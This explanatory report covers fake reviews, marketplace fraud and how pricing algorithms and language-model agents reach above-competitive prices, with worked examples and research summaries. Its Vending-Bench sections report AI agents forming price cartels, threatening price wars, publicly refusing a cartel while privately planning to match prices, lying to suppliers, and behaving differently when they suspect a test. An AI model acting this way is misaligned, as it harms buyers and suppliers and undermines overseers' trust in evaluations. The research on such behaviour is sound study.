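Meng and colleagues argue that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. Requiring it makes each fake review more expensive: a hundred reviews of the $25 item would cost the seller about $1,900, however cheaply a model writes them. But a verified-purchase label is weak evidence that a review is honest. Among the products in the Amazon study, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it left up.

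Sellers have also found ways to get the label without a willing reviewer. Some sent packages to random addresses registered with Amazon accounts, according to *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, and others attached existing reviews to a different product. *Demand for fake business reviews has skyrocketed this year*, a recent article on Startups.co.uk, still lists the second trick among the biggest problems. A marketplace can make this trick harder by tying each review permanently to the exact item sold.

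Delaying publication would help because Amazon often deletes fake reviews too late. It deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, but the median deletion came 53 days after posting. By then the seller had usually benefited, since the median recruiting campaign lasted six days and the rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. If Amazon had held every review for 53 days and caught the same fakes, about half of the deleted reviews would never have appeared. However, a warning about a charger that overheats would also have waited more than seven weeks. A marketplace could instead publish the text immediately and leave the star rating out of the product's average until it finishes its checks.

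Giving more weight to accounts with a long history reduces the influence of new accounts, including those of honest newcomers, and raises the price of old ones. The Amazon sellers already recruited people with past reviews, so this rule would have done little to stop them. Account history is more useful for finding suspicious patterns. In the March 2020 purge, Amazon concentrated its deletions on particular reviewers rather than particular products.

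Sellers who recruit reviewers from the same Facebook groups tend to end up with the same reviewers. The paid reviewers in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) belonged to an average of six groups each. If a dozen people have all praised the same humidifier, dental flosser and bug zapper from unrelated sellers, the overlap is suspicious even when every review reads well. Network analysis looks for this kind of overlap across many sellers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) applies it to products from the Facebook groups.

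A seller with thousands of Sybil accounts could avoid this overlap by using each account for only one fake review. But each account would still need a payment method, an address and enough ordinary activity to pass as a customer. Combining purchase checks with network analysis therefore forces the seller to spend more on goods and accounts, and using a language model to write better reviews doesn't reduce either expense.

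### When an agent made the purchase

A "Verified Purchase" label shows that an account paid for an item, not that anyone used it. He et al. note that in many cases the paid reviewer hadn't even opened the package. When an agent places the order, the label still proves the payment but no longer suggests that a person chose the product.

An agent could carry out most of a bought-review scheme on its own. It could find the product, pay for it, wait before writing the review, and collect the refund. The seller would no longer need to recruit reviewers in Facebook groups, though somebody would still have to supply the accounts and receive the parcels.

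An honest shopper's agent can also produce a worthless review. If the marketplace asks for feedback on a camera and the agent answers from the listing and the delivery record, it may praise the smooth shutter before the shopper has used the camera. The agent could accurately report the price and the delivery details in the tracking record, but only someone who has used the camera can report on the shutter.

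The marketplace could therefore replace the single label with separate facts, such as whether the item arrived, whether the buyer kept it past the return period, and whether a person confirmed the review. A dishonest principal can confirm any review, so confirmation would mainly stop agents with honest principals from inventing opinions. Proof that the buyer kept the item is harder to fake, but a seller can still refund the buyer outside the marketplace.

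### What the law forbids

In the United States, the main instrument is the FTC's Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials (16 CFR Part 465), in force since October 21, 2024. A review is fake under the rule if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product, or materially misrepresents the experience. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists five other prohibited practices:

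- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- insiders' reviews that hide their connection to the business
- supposedly independent review sites that the reviewed business controls
- suppression of unfavorable reviews
- fake signs of popularity, such as bought followers

Whether a review is fake depends on the reviewer's experience, not on who or what wrote the text. Honest buyers can therefore use AI to write their reviews.

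The maximum penalty under the FTC's Consumer Review Rule is $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). If a court counted each fake review separately, a hundred could cost a seller $5.3 million. Enforcement began slowly. The FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025 and announced its first known case under the rule in April 2026, against the makers of the children's height supplement TruHeight. The complaint alleged that employees had written reviews, that customers had received free products or discounts for five-star reviews, and that bots had run social media profiles posing as real users. The final order included a $4 million judgment, but the defendants must pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they couldn't afford the full amount.

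In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of advertising fictitious local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews for them. The suit seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews, according to Newsroom America. The claims also covered broken shipping promises and misleading statements about supply chains, so the sum is a poor guide to what misconduct with reviews alone would cost a company.

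The FTC has retreated from regulating tools that can generate fake reviews. In 2024 it barred Rytr from offering a review generator because, it said, the feature had little or no legitimate use. It set that order aside in December 2025. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review its existing orders. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had dissented from the 2024 decision, objecting to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might misuse it. This leaves people who post or buy fake reviews as the main targets of enforcement.

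The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is stricter than the US rule on businesses that publish reviews. Since April 6, 2025, it has banned fake reviews and undisclosed rewards for reviews. It also requires businesses to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove such reviews, according to Bristows' *The CMA's crackdown on fake reviews continues*. A site can break this law by showing an average rating that includes reviews it knows to be fake. None of the US rule's six prohibitions requires a site to look for fake reviews that other people have posted.

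The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the UK law, can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It first examined more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 of them, and 90% of those 54 made changes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On March 27, 2026, the CMA announced its first formal fake-review cases under the act (TLT, *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*). It is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews and, in a separate case, whether the food company Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews (BCLP, *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*).

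A duty on publishers is useful because many sellers are hard to reach. He et al. found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. A British or American regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a small exporter in Shenzhen, but it can fine the marketplace that displays the exporter's reviews. The Singapore regulator had an easier task because the clients were local. Forty-five businesses admitted buying the reviews, and agreed to remove them and display a public apology for six months.

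### Cloned shops, false listings and refund claims

Fraud by sellers and buyers also used to take time. To clone a shop, a fraudster copies its photos, descriptions and name, then takes orders and never ships them. An agent can do this for hundreds of shops, rewrite each description so the copies don't match, and answer customers' questions while payments come in. False listings work the same way but don't imitate a real shop. A low price for a film camera that doesn't exist may attract shopping agents as well as people.

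In the first half of 2025, TikTok Shop blocked over 70 million fake products, closed more than 700,000 seller accounts for fraudulent sales and turned away 1.4 million sellers, according to *Demand for fake business reviews has skyrocketed this year*. These figures suggest a large problem, but they don't show how much of it involves AI. They are the company's own counts of its enforcement, so they could rise because fraud increased or because checks improved. One person may also have held many of the closed accounts.

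Identity checks make it harder for a fraudulent seller to open a replacement account. The marketplace can also hold a new seller's payments until tracking shows delivery, which makes it less profitable to take orders and disappear. A fraudster can still ship an empty box, but the postage and delay on every order make mass fraud slower and more expensive.

Buyers can cheat sellers too. A marketplace may refund a cheap mug when the customer sends a photo of it in pieces, because return postage would cost more than the mug. A buyer can now use an image model to make an intact mug look broken. It is unclear how common this has become. Each small shop may see only one plausible claim, but the marketplace can see when the same account has reported broken goods to 40 shops.

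The marketplace should compare damage claims by account, payment card and delivery address, and require a return when the pattern looks unusual or the item is expensive, so that the seller doesn't have to rely on a photo. It shouldn't treat a large number of claims from one brand of agent as proof of fraud, since Muse and similar agents also make it easier to report real damage.

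## How pricing agents reach prices above the competitive level

Buyers can overpay even when every review is genuine and every listing is accurate. If two shops sell similar phone cables and both let software set their prices, each program may learn that cutting its price only leads the other shop to cut too. Both prices then stay high.

Economists use the competitive price as a benchmark. At that price, no seller can earn more in the current period by changing only its own price. Sellers can keep prices above this level by agreeing to do so, which is explicit collusion, or by reacting to each other's prices without an agreement, which is tacit collusion. Competition law mainly targets agreements, but buyers pay the same high prices in both cases.

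### Two sellers, worked through

Suppose a phone cable costs each shop $1. If shop i charges p_i and its rival charges p_j, shop i sells

Q_i = 10 − 2p_i + p_j

cables a day. When it raises its price by a dollar, it loses two sales, and the rival gains one.

The shop's daily profit is (p_i − 1)(10 − 2p_i + p_j). When its rival charges p_j, the shop earns the most by charging p_i = 3 + p_j/4, its best response. If the rival charges $5, the best response is $4.25. Both shops are at their best response only when both charge $4, so $4 is the competitive price. Each then sells six cables a day and earns $18.

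If the shops chose one price p together, each would earn (p − 1)(10 − p) dollars a day, which is highest when p is $5.50. At that price, each would sell 4.5 cables a day on average and earn $20.25. But if the shops cared only about today's profit, neither would keep its price at $5.50. If one shop charged $5.50, the other would earn the most by charging about $4.38. The shop that cut its price would then earn $22.78, and the other would earn $15.19.

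The high price can last if a cut today brings lower prices tomorrow. Suppose each shop answers any cut by charging $4 forever. A shop that cheats gains $2.53 once and then loses $2.25 every day. How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. Keeping the high price pays if

20.25/(1 − δ) ≥ 22.78 + 18δ/(1 − δ).

This rearranges to δ ≥ (22.78 − 20.25)/(22.78 − 18), or about 0.53. For shops that change prices daily, a dollar tomorrow is worth almost a dollar today, so impatience rarely stops them from keeping prices high. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, because two days at $4 cost the cheater about $4.50, more than it gained by cheating.

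Smaller increases are easier to sustain, as the same calculation shows for three shared prices.

| Shared price | Daily profit per shop | One-day gain from the best undercut | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | $19.25 | $0.28 | 0.18 |
| $5.00 | $20.00 | $1.13 | 0.36 |
| $5.50 | $20.25 | $2.53 | 0.53 |

At $5, the shops already get 89% of the extra profit with less than half the temptation to cheat. A marketplace that looked only for the highest prices would therefore miss much of the problem.

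Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a rule of the same form. Their sellers can undercut only to the competitive price, which would lower the threshold in the cable example to 0.50. They also add ρ, the chance that the rival notices a cut. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)),

where D is the cheater's profit, C the profit at the high price and N the profit at the competitive price. With the best undercut from the example, a rival that notices half of all cuts raises the threshold from 0.53 to 0.69. If it notices none, no amount of patience is enough. Marketplaces display prices publicly, so a seller's software can check its rivals every few minutes and miss very little.

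This arithmetic shows that a high price can last, but not how two sellers who never speak would find one.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can find one by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row of the table is a situation s, here the prices that both sellers charged last period. Each column is a price p that the program could charge now. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the profit that this price will bring, including later profit. After each period, the program updates the entry it used:

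Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest estimate in that situation. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time. Because each situation includes the rival's last price, the program can learn to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, without explicit instructions to do so.

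Pairs of these programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since both programs might have failed to find a more profitable price. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually raised their prices back. This punishment lasted only a few periods, but it usually made the original cut unprofitable, much as in the cable example.

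According to Keppo and colleagues, the result also held with unequal costs, randomly varying demand and more sellers. Training time is a bigger weakness. The study counted a program as settled only after its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. At one price change an hour, that check alone would take more than 11 years. A seller could train the program in a simulator first, but it would then face rivals it had not trained against.

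Language models don't need this training, because the text they learned from already includes a great deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had them set prices in a similar market. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. The researchers also tested the agents in situations that had not come up during the game, and found that the prospect of a price war helped keep prices up. This is weaker evidence of punishment than a rival's response to a forced price cut, because an agent that expects retaliation may hold its price even if the rival would never retaliate.

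### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Fish and colleagues mostly matched similar agents with each other, but real sellers use different software and have different goals. Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when agents differ in these ways. Their main agent used a 32-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek. Each period, it received its unit cost of $1, its discount factor, its last plan and up to 100 rounds of past prices and profits. It then set a price and wrote a new plan. It did not receive the demand formula, which, with two sellers, gives a competitive price of $1.47 and a joint-profit price of $1.92.

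Each market ran ten times. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to maximize only current profit settled at $1.47.

When one agent was patient and the other was not, the average price was 10% above the competitive level. This only partly fits the theory, which predicts the competitive price of $1.47 because a seller with a discount factor of zero ignores future punishment. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one about $1.60. Under the demand formula, the best response to $1.65 is about $1.55, so the short-sighted agent did not undercut enough.

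When only one agent could see its rival's prices, the increase fell to 7%. In a typical run, the agent without that data stayed at $1.60. The other tried $1.65, got no reaction and settled at $1.55, close to its best response of $1.53. Prices stayed above $1.47 in that run largely because one seller didn't adjust, which looks more like a mistake than collusion.

According to the paper, prices were 36% above the competitive price with three agents and 3% above it with five. But these percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, which falls as more sellers join. The table instead uses competitive prices recalculated for each number of sellers from the paper's demand formula.

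| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Increase over that price | Published increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 36% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | 3% |

With five sellers, prices therefore fell but stayed above the competitive level. The prices never settled, and $1.51 is the average of only the lowest price in the last period of each run, so the typical price was probably higher. With three sellers, $2.00 maximizes their joint profit, but the agents may have reached it partly because it is a round number.

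Pairing different kinds of software disrupted coordination more than pairing models of different sizes. When a language model faced a trained Q-learning program, prices never settled, and the lowest price at the end averaged 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the program kept learning. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, the increase over the competitive level was still 21%. In a typical run, the larger model held a steady price and the smaller one eventually followed it.

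When some tests were repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five times each, two patient agents charged an average of $2.31. That is 57% above the competitive price of $1.47 and well above the joint-profit price. By the paper's demand formula, each seller would earn only about 7% more at $2.31 than at $1.47, so buyers lost far more than sellers gained. Prices were still 36% above the competitive price when the agents had unequal patience and 42% above it when they had unequal data. A marketplace can't rely on such differences between agents to protect buyers from every model.

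### When agents can message each other

All of these agents could communicate only through their prices. Sellers' agents that can also send messages can agree on a price, but they then have to keep to it.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has observed agents reaching prices above the competitive level in a simulated vending-machine business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but Andon scores each one separately. In the July 2026 games, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human names for them, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

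Customers in the arena almost always buy the cheapest drink, which makes cheating more tempting than in the cable example. If three machines share sales equally at a high price, one can roughly triple its sales by charging a cent less. If the others would respond by permanently cutting their prices to cost, the agreement holds only when the discount factor is at least two-thirds.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel early in 2026 and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that its successor, Opus 4.8, fixed prices less often. In one case, Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that didn't keep to the agreed price.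 Unlike Calvano's programs, which had to learn punishment by trial and error, an agent that can write can announce it in advance.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, June 2026) describes five arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of these proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination too.

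In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, it refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so the refusal would have looked honest to anyone who read only the messages.

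Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played six games in July. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the games, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These counts don't adjust for how many truces each agent made. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

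Opus 5 broke truces in the arena but didn't win. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Several reports credit Opus 5 with a balance of $11,182, but it earned that when running a machine alone.

The simulation's rules probably made truces less stable than they would be between real sellers. In the arena test of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, agents were told that only the most profitable would keep operating and the rest would be shut down, according to *Andon Labs*, an online index to Anthropic's safety report on that model. An agent with such instructions gains little from a high price that helps its rivals equally, whereas a real merchant would still benefit from the extra profit. The simulated year also has a fixed end, so an agent that breaks a truce near the end has little future profit to lose.

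### The September games

Three newer models did not collude in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026), which covers four arena games among them and six solo runs of each. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

That contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, but the opponents also changed. A cartel needs at least two willing members, and Opus 5.5 faced two rivals that didn't collude either. Four games are too few to show that collusion has disappeared. A group that formed cartels in half of its games would still have a one-in-16 chance of forming none in four games.

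All three models deceived their suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. xAI's Grok 4.7 also misquoted suppliers' prices and made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

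General honesty therefore doesn't explain why these models avoided cartels. A seller's agent that doesn't collude with competitors could still lie to a buyer about a rival offer for a used camera.

### Whether the agents thought the market was real

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently with real customers. Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson raised this concern in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), saying it was unclear whether the models recognized that they were in an experiment.

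Sometimes agents clearly knew that they were in a simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the vending benchmark during a solo run, including how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were part of the test. It also placed small orders, so it missed bulk discounts, and it finished twelfth. Andon, which developed the benchmark, thought that the model's caution explained only part of the poor result.

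If agents suspect they are in a simulation, the results could overstate or understate how much they would collude in a real market. In one case, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination, and went ahead. In another, it declined because collusion was probably against the rules. Fable 5 considered withholding refunds because the customers were simulated. Agents like these might collude less with real money at stake, or more if they thought nobody was checking.

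Evidence from a test unrelated to prices suggests that newer models may behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the test's instructions saying that the test was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative.

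*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's audits, which suggest that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 32% of test conversations with Opus 5 and 36% with Opus 5.5. Such a small rise seems unlikely to explain the whole change from six cartels in six games to none in four. But the audits used different tasks and don't show how often either model recognized the arena as a test.

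### Evidence from real prices

Studies of real markets avoid this problem, but they mostly cover older pricing software. The best-known, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing software widely around 2017. Assad and colleagues had no list of adopters, so they looked for stations whose pricing had suddenly changed in ways typical of software.

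Petrol stations that appeared to adopt the software raised their profit margins only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted it. This pattern fits tacit collusion better than it fits software that simply responded better to demand, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. The result may also depend on petrol being unusually easy to compare and on new stations taking time to open.

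Many marketplace sellers already use repricing software, which automatically changes a price when a rival's price changes. Most of it follows fixed rules and isn't an AI agent. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) found more than 500 sellers whose prices tracked others' so closely that software was probably setting them. Repricing software can intensify competition by quickly undercutting rivals. But *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2022) found that some Amazon sellers set their software to raise prices regularly in the hope that rivals would follow. If a rival's software always charges a cent less than the cheapest competitor, it will automatically follow the increase.

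Software can raise prices even without agreements, threats of punishment or invitations to follow. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers that changed their prices at different speeds. In the cable example, suppose one shop sets its price once a week and the other immediately charges its best response, 3 + p/4. The slow shop knows that its rival will match any cut with a cut of its own, so it does best at $4.21, and the fast shop then charges $4.05. Both prices are above $4, and both shops earn more than $18.

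### What the laboratory leaves out

A common objection to the experiments is that their markets are too simple. Each market has the same few sellers throughout, with one product each and constant costs. On a real marketplace, a high price attracts new sellers, costs change, and the operator's ranking rules affect who gets the sale. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that the results for Q-learning also depend on details such as how a program explores new prices.

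When algorithms also bid for advertising, buyers can end up paying less. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that when shoppers find it hard to search, sellers' algorithms can learn to bid less for advertising. This lowers the sellers' costs, so prices can fall below the competitive level, but the marketplace loses advertising revenue.

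The objection is strongest as a reason not to use the laboratory percentages as forecasts. The 22% for two patient agents comes from one demand formula and one model, and GPT-5-mini produced 57% with the same formula. The objection is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, because some of the missing details make high prices easier to sustain. Public prices make undercutting easy to detect. If many sellers subscribe to the same repricing tool or use the same AI model, the market looks more like the pairs of identical agents that raised prices most. Even simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

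Companies have started giving pricing decisions to AI. Delta Airlines announced that it was using generative AI to help set some domestic fares. Keppo and colleagues found that pricing by language models was too recent for large-scale field data, so nobody can yet say how much these agents have raised prices on marketplaces, if at all. The German results suggest looking first at products with only two or three sellers, all of which use pricing software. A marketplace can compare prices before and after the last of these sellers adopted the software, and check the messages between their agents for further evidence.

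## What can stop pricing agents from coordinating

Pricing agents keep prices high when a price cut wins too few extra sales or provokes too much retaliation. A marketplace can influence both, because it decides which sellers shoppers see.

### Showing only the cheapest seller

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two ranking rules. Under the simpler one, price-directed prominence, shoppers see only the sellers with the lowest prices. The marketplace can apply this rule without knowing sellers' costs.

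The two cable shops from the earlier example have costs of $1, a competitive price of $4 and a most profitable shared price of $5.50. Suppose the marketplace shows only the cheaper shop and picks one at random if they tie. With the same demand, a shop that appears alone sells 15 − 1.5p cables a day at price p.

If the shops compete, they undercut each other for the single place until the price reaches $1. If they collude at $5.50, whichever shop appears earns $30.38 that day, so each averages $15.19. A shop that cheats by charging $5.49 gets the place for certain and doubles its profit, but its rival can charge $1 from the next day on and leave it with no profit. Colluding therefore pays if the discount factor is at least 0.50. The threshold was 0.53 without the rule, so patient agents can collude about as easily as before.

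Buyers are then worse off, because some of them wanted the hidden shop's cable. The table shows their consumer surplus, which is the most they would have paid for the cables minus what they paid.

| What shoppers see | Price | Cables sold per day | Consumer surplus per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops, competing | $4.00 | 12 | $36.00 |
| Both shops, colluding | $5.50 | 9 | $20.25 |
| One shop, colluding | $5.50 | 6.75 | $15.19 |
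| One shop, competing | $1.00 | 13.5 | $60.75 |

At any given price, hiding one of the two shops reduces buyers' surplus by a quarter, so the rule helps buyers only if it lowers the price enough to make up for that loss. In Johnson and colleagues' model, buyers gain from the rule when sellers compete, even if the marketplace hides up to about 63% of the products. If sellers collude fully, the rule lowers prices a little, but buyers always lose overall.

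### Protecting the seller that cuts its price

The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, also rewards past low prices. The cheapest seller gets the place and keeps it in the next period as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed cushion. With a cushion of $1.50, cheating on the $5.50 agreement works like this:

1. One shop charges $5.49, takes the place and earns about $30 that day instead of an average of $15.19.
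2. The next day it lowers its price to $2.50. To take the place, its rival would have to charge less than $1, which is below cost.
3. The first shop therefore keeps the place at $2.50 and earns $16.88 a day, which is still more than it earned by colluding.

The cheater gains on the first day and on every later day, so even very patient shops have no reason to keep the agreement. Each wants to be the first to cut its price, and in theory this competition drives the price down to cost. But this depends on the protected price being high enough. Below about $1.32, a shop earns less at the protected price than it would by colluding, and patient shops might still collude.

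Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning programs, the kind that learned to punish price cuts in Calvano's experiments. They varied how similar the products were and what share of shoppers saw only one seller.

| Products | Rule | Shoppers who see one seller | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly different | Simple | 100% | −7% | −7% |
| Fairly different | Dynamic | 96% | −18% | +25% |
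| Close substitutes | Simple | 100% | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes | Dynamic | 99% | −15% | +75% |

The results for the dynamic rule are the best among all the shares tested, so they somewhat overstate its effect. For the fairly different products, the price fell 18%, from $1.68 to about $1.38, which is below the competitive price of $1.47. For close substitutes, the price fell from $1.74 to about $1.48, still far above the competitive price of $1.10. With three sellers of fairly different products, the best gain in consumer surplus was 13%.

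The dynamic rule did much worse when every shopper saw only one seller. The hidden seller then sold nothing across a wide range of prices, so its program couldn't learn that a lower price would help. The programs also had no information about which seller held the protected place. Adding this information raised the best gain for fairly different products from 25% to 50%. A marketplace that adopts the rule should announce it, tell sellers who holds the protected place, and let some shoppers see every seller.

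The published version, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), again concludes that lower prices may require rules that look at past behavior and treat sellers unequally. Such rules can hurt honest sellers. If a supplier raises its prices, the seller in the protected place must absorb the increase or risk losing the place. A newcomer with slightly lower costs can't get in, because it has to beat the current price by more than the cushion.

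Johnson and colleagues' *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* (2023) considers two softer versions. One cancels the advantage at random times, which gives newcomers a chance and can still push prices down to cost. The other shows k sellers out of n, and works if k(k − 1)e^(a/μ) < n − k, where a is the products' quality and μ measures how different they are. With the values used for the fairly different products (a = 2, μ = 1/4), a marketplace that shows two sellers would need almost 6,000 in total to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller markets might also work, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

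In the model, every product has the same quality. For used cameras, a rule that favors the lowest price would favor those with faults such as sticking shutters, so the rule is better suited to identical new goods, with shipping included in the price. The rule also relies on shoppers not seeing the other sellers. Ranking expensive sellers lower would not work on an agent that reads all 400 listings, though such an agent would also put downward pressure on prices by comparing them. According to Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces*, whether a marketplace wants lower prices depends on the fees it charges.

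### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

Other experiments try to change the agents' behavior directly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods in a market with a competitive price of $1.47 and a joint-profit price of $1.93. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but couldn't send messages. Garra measures the result with a collusion index:

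Δ = (average price − competitive price) / (joint-profit price − competitive price)

An index of 0 means the competitive price, and 1 means the price that a single owner of both shops would choose. Garra compared three remedies with no intervention:

- The warning told agents that someone was monitoring the market.
- The expected-damages scheme deducted a penalty from each agent's profit. The penalty was the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a chance of detection, which rose with prices. The agents saw only their reduced profit, not the formula.
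- The extra seller charged random prices centered on $1.47.

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The extra seller lowered the competitive price to about $1.38, and the table measures the seller's effect against that lower price. Part of the effect comes from ordinary competition from a third shop. A marketplace could encourage more sellers to join, but running a shop that sets prices at random would be hard to justify to the sellers it undercuts.

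The damages scheme is more practical and needed only small penalties, which averaged under 5% of profit by the end. But Garra's regulator knew the competitive price exactly. A real marketplace would have to estimate it from costs it can't see, and might penalize an honest seller whose supplier charges more.

These results come from one model, with seven runs per condition, and apply only to agents instructed not to undermine profitability. Agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more averaged $1.40 without any remedy. The wording of a seller's instructions therefore mattered more than the warning, and a marketplace normally can't see those instructions.

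### Training agents to have different goals

Developers can also change what an agent tries to achieve. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples from simple economic games. Each example gave the best choice for a stated set of preferences. The "rational" version learned to maximize its own payoff. The "moral" version also learned to take into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

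Pairs of agents then set prices in a market like Garra's. With instructions that favored high prices, ordinary GPT-4o agents charged an average of $1.84 (25% above the competitive level), rational agents $1.73 (17% above) and moral agents $1.64 (11% above). With instructions that encouraged competition, the averages were $1.53, $1.48 and $1.44, respectively.

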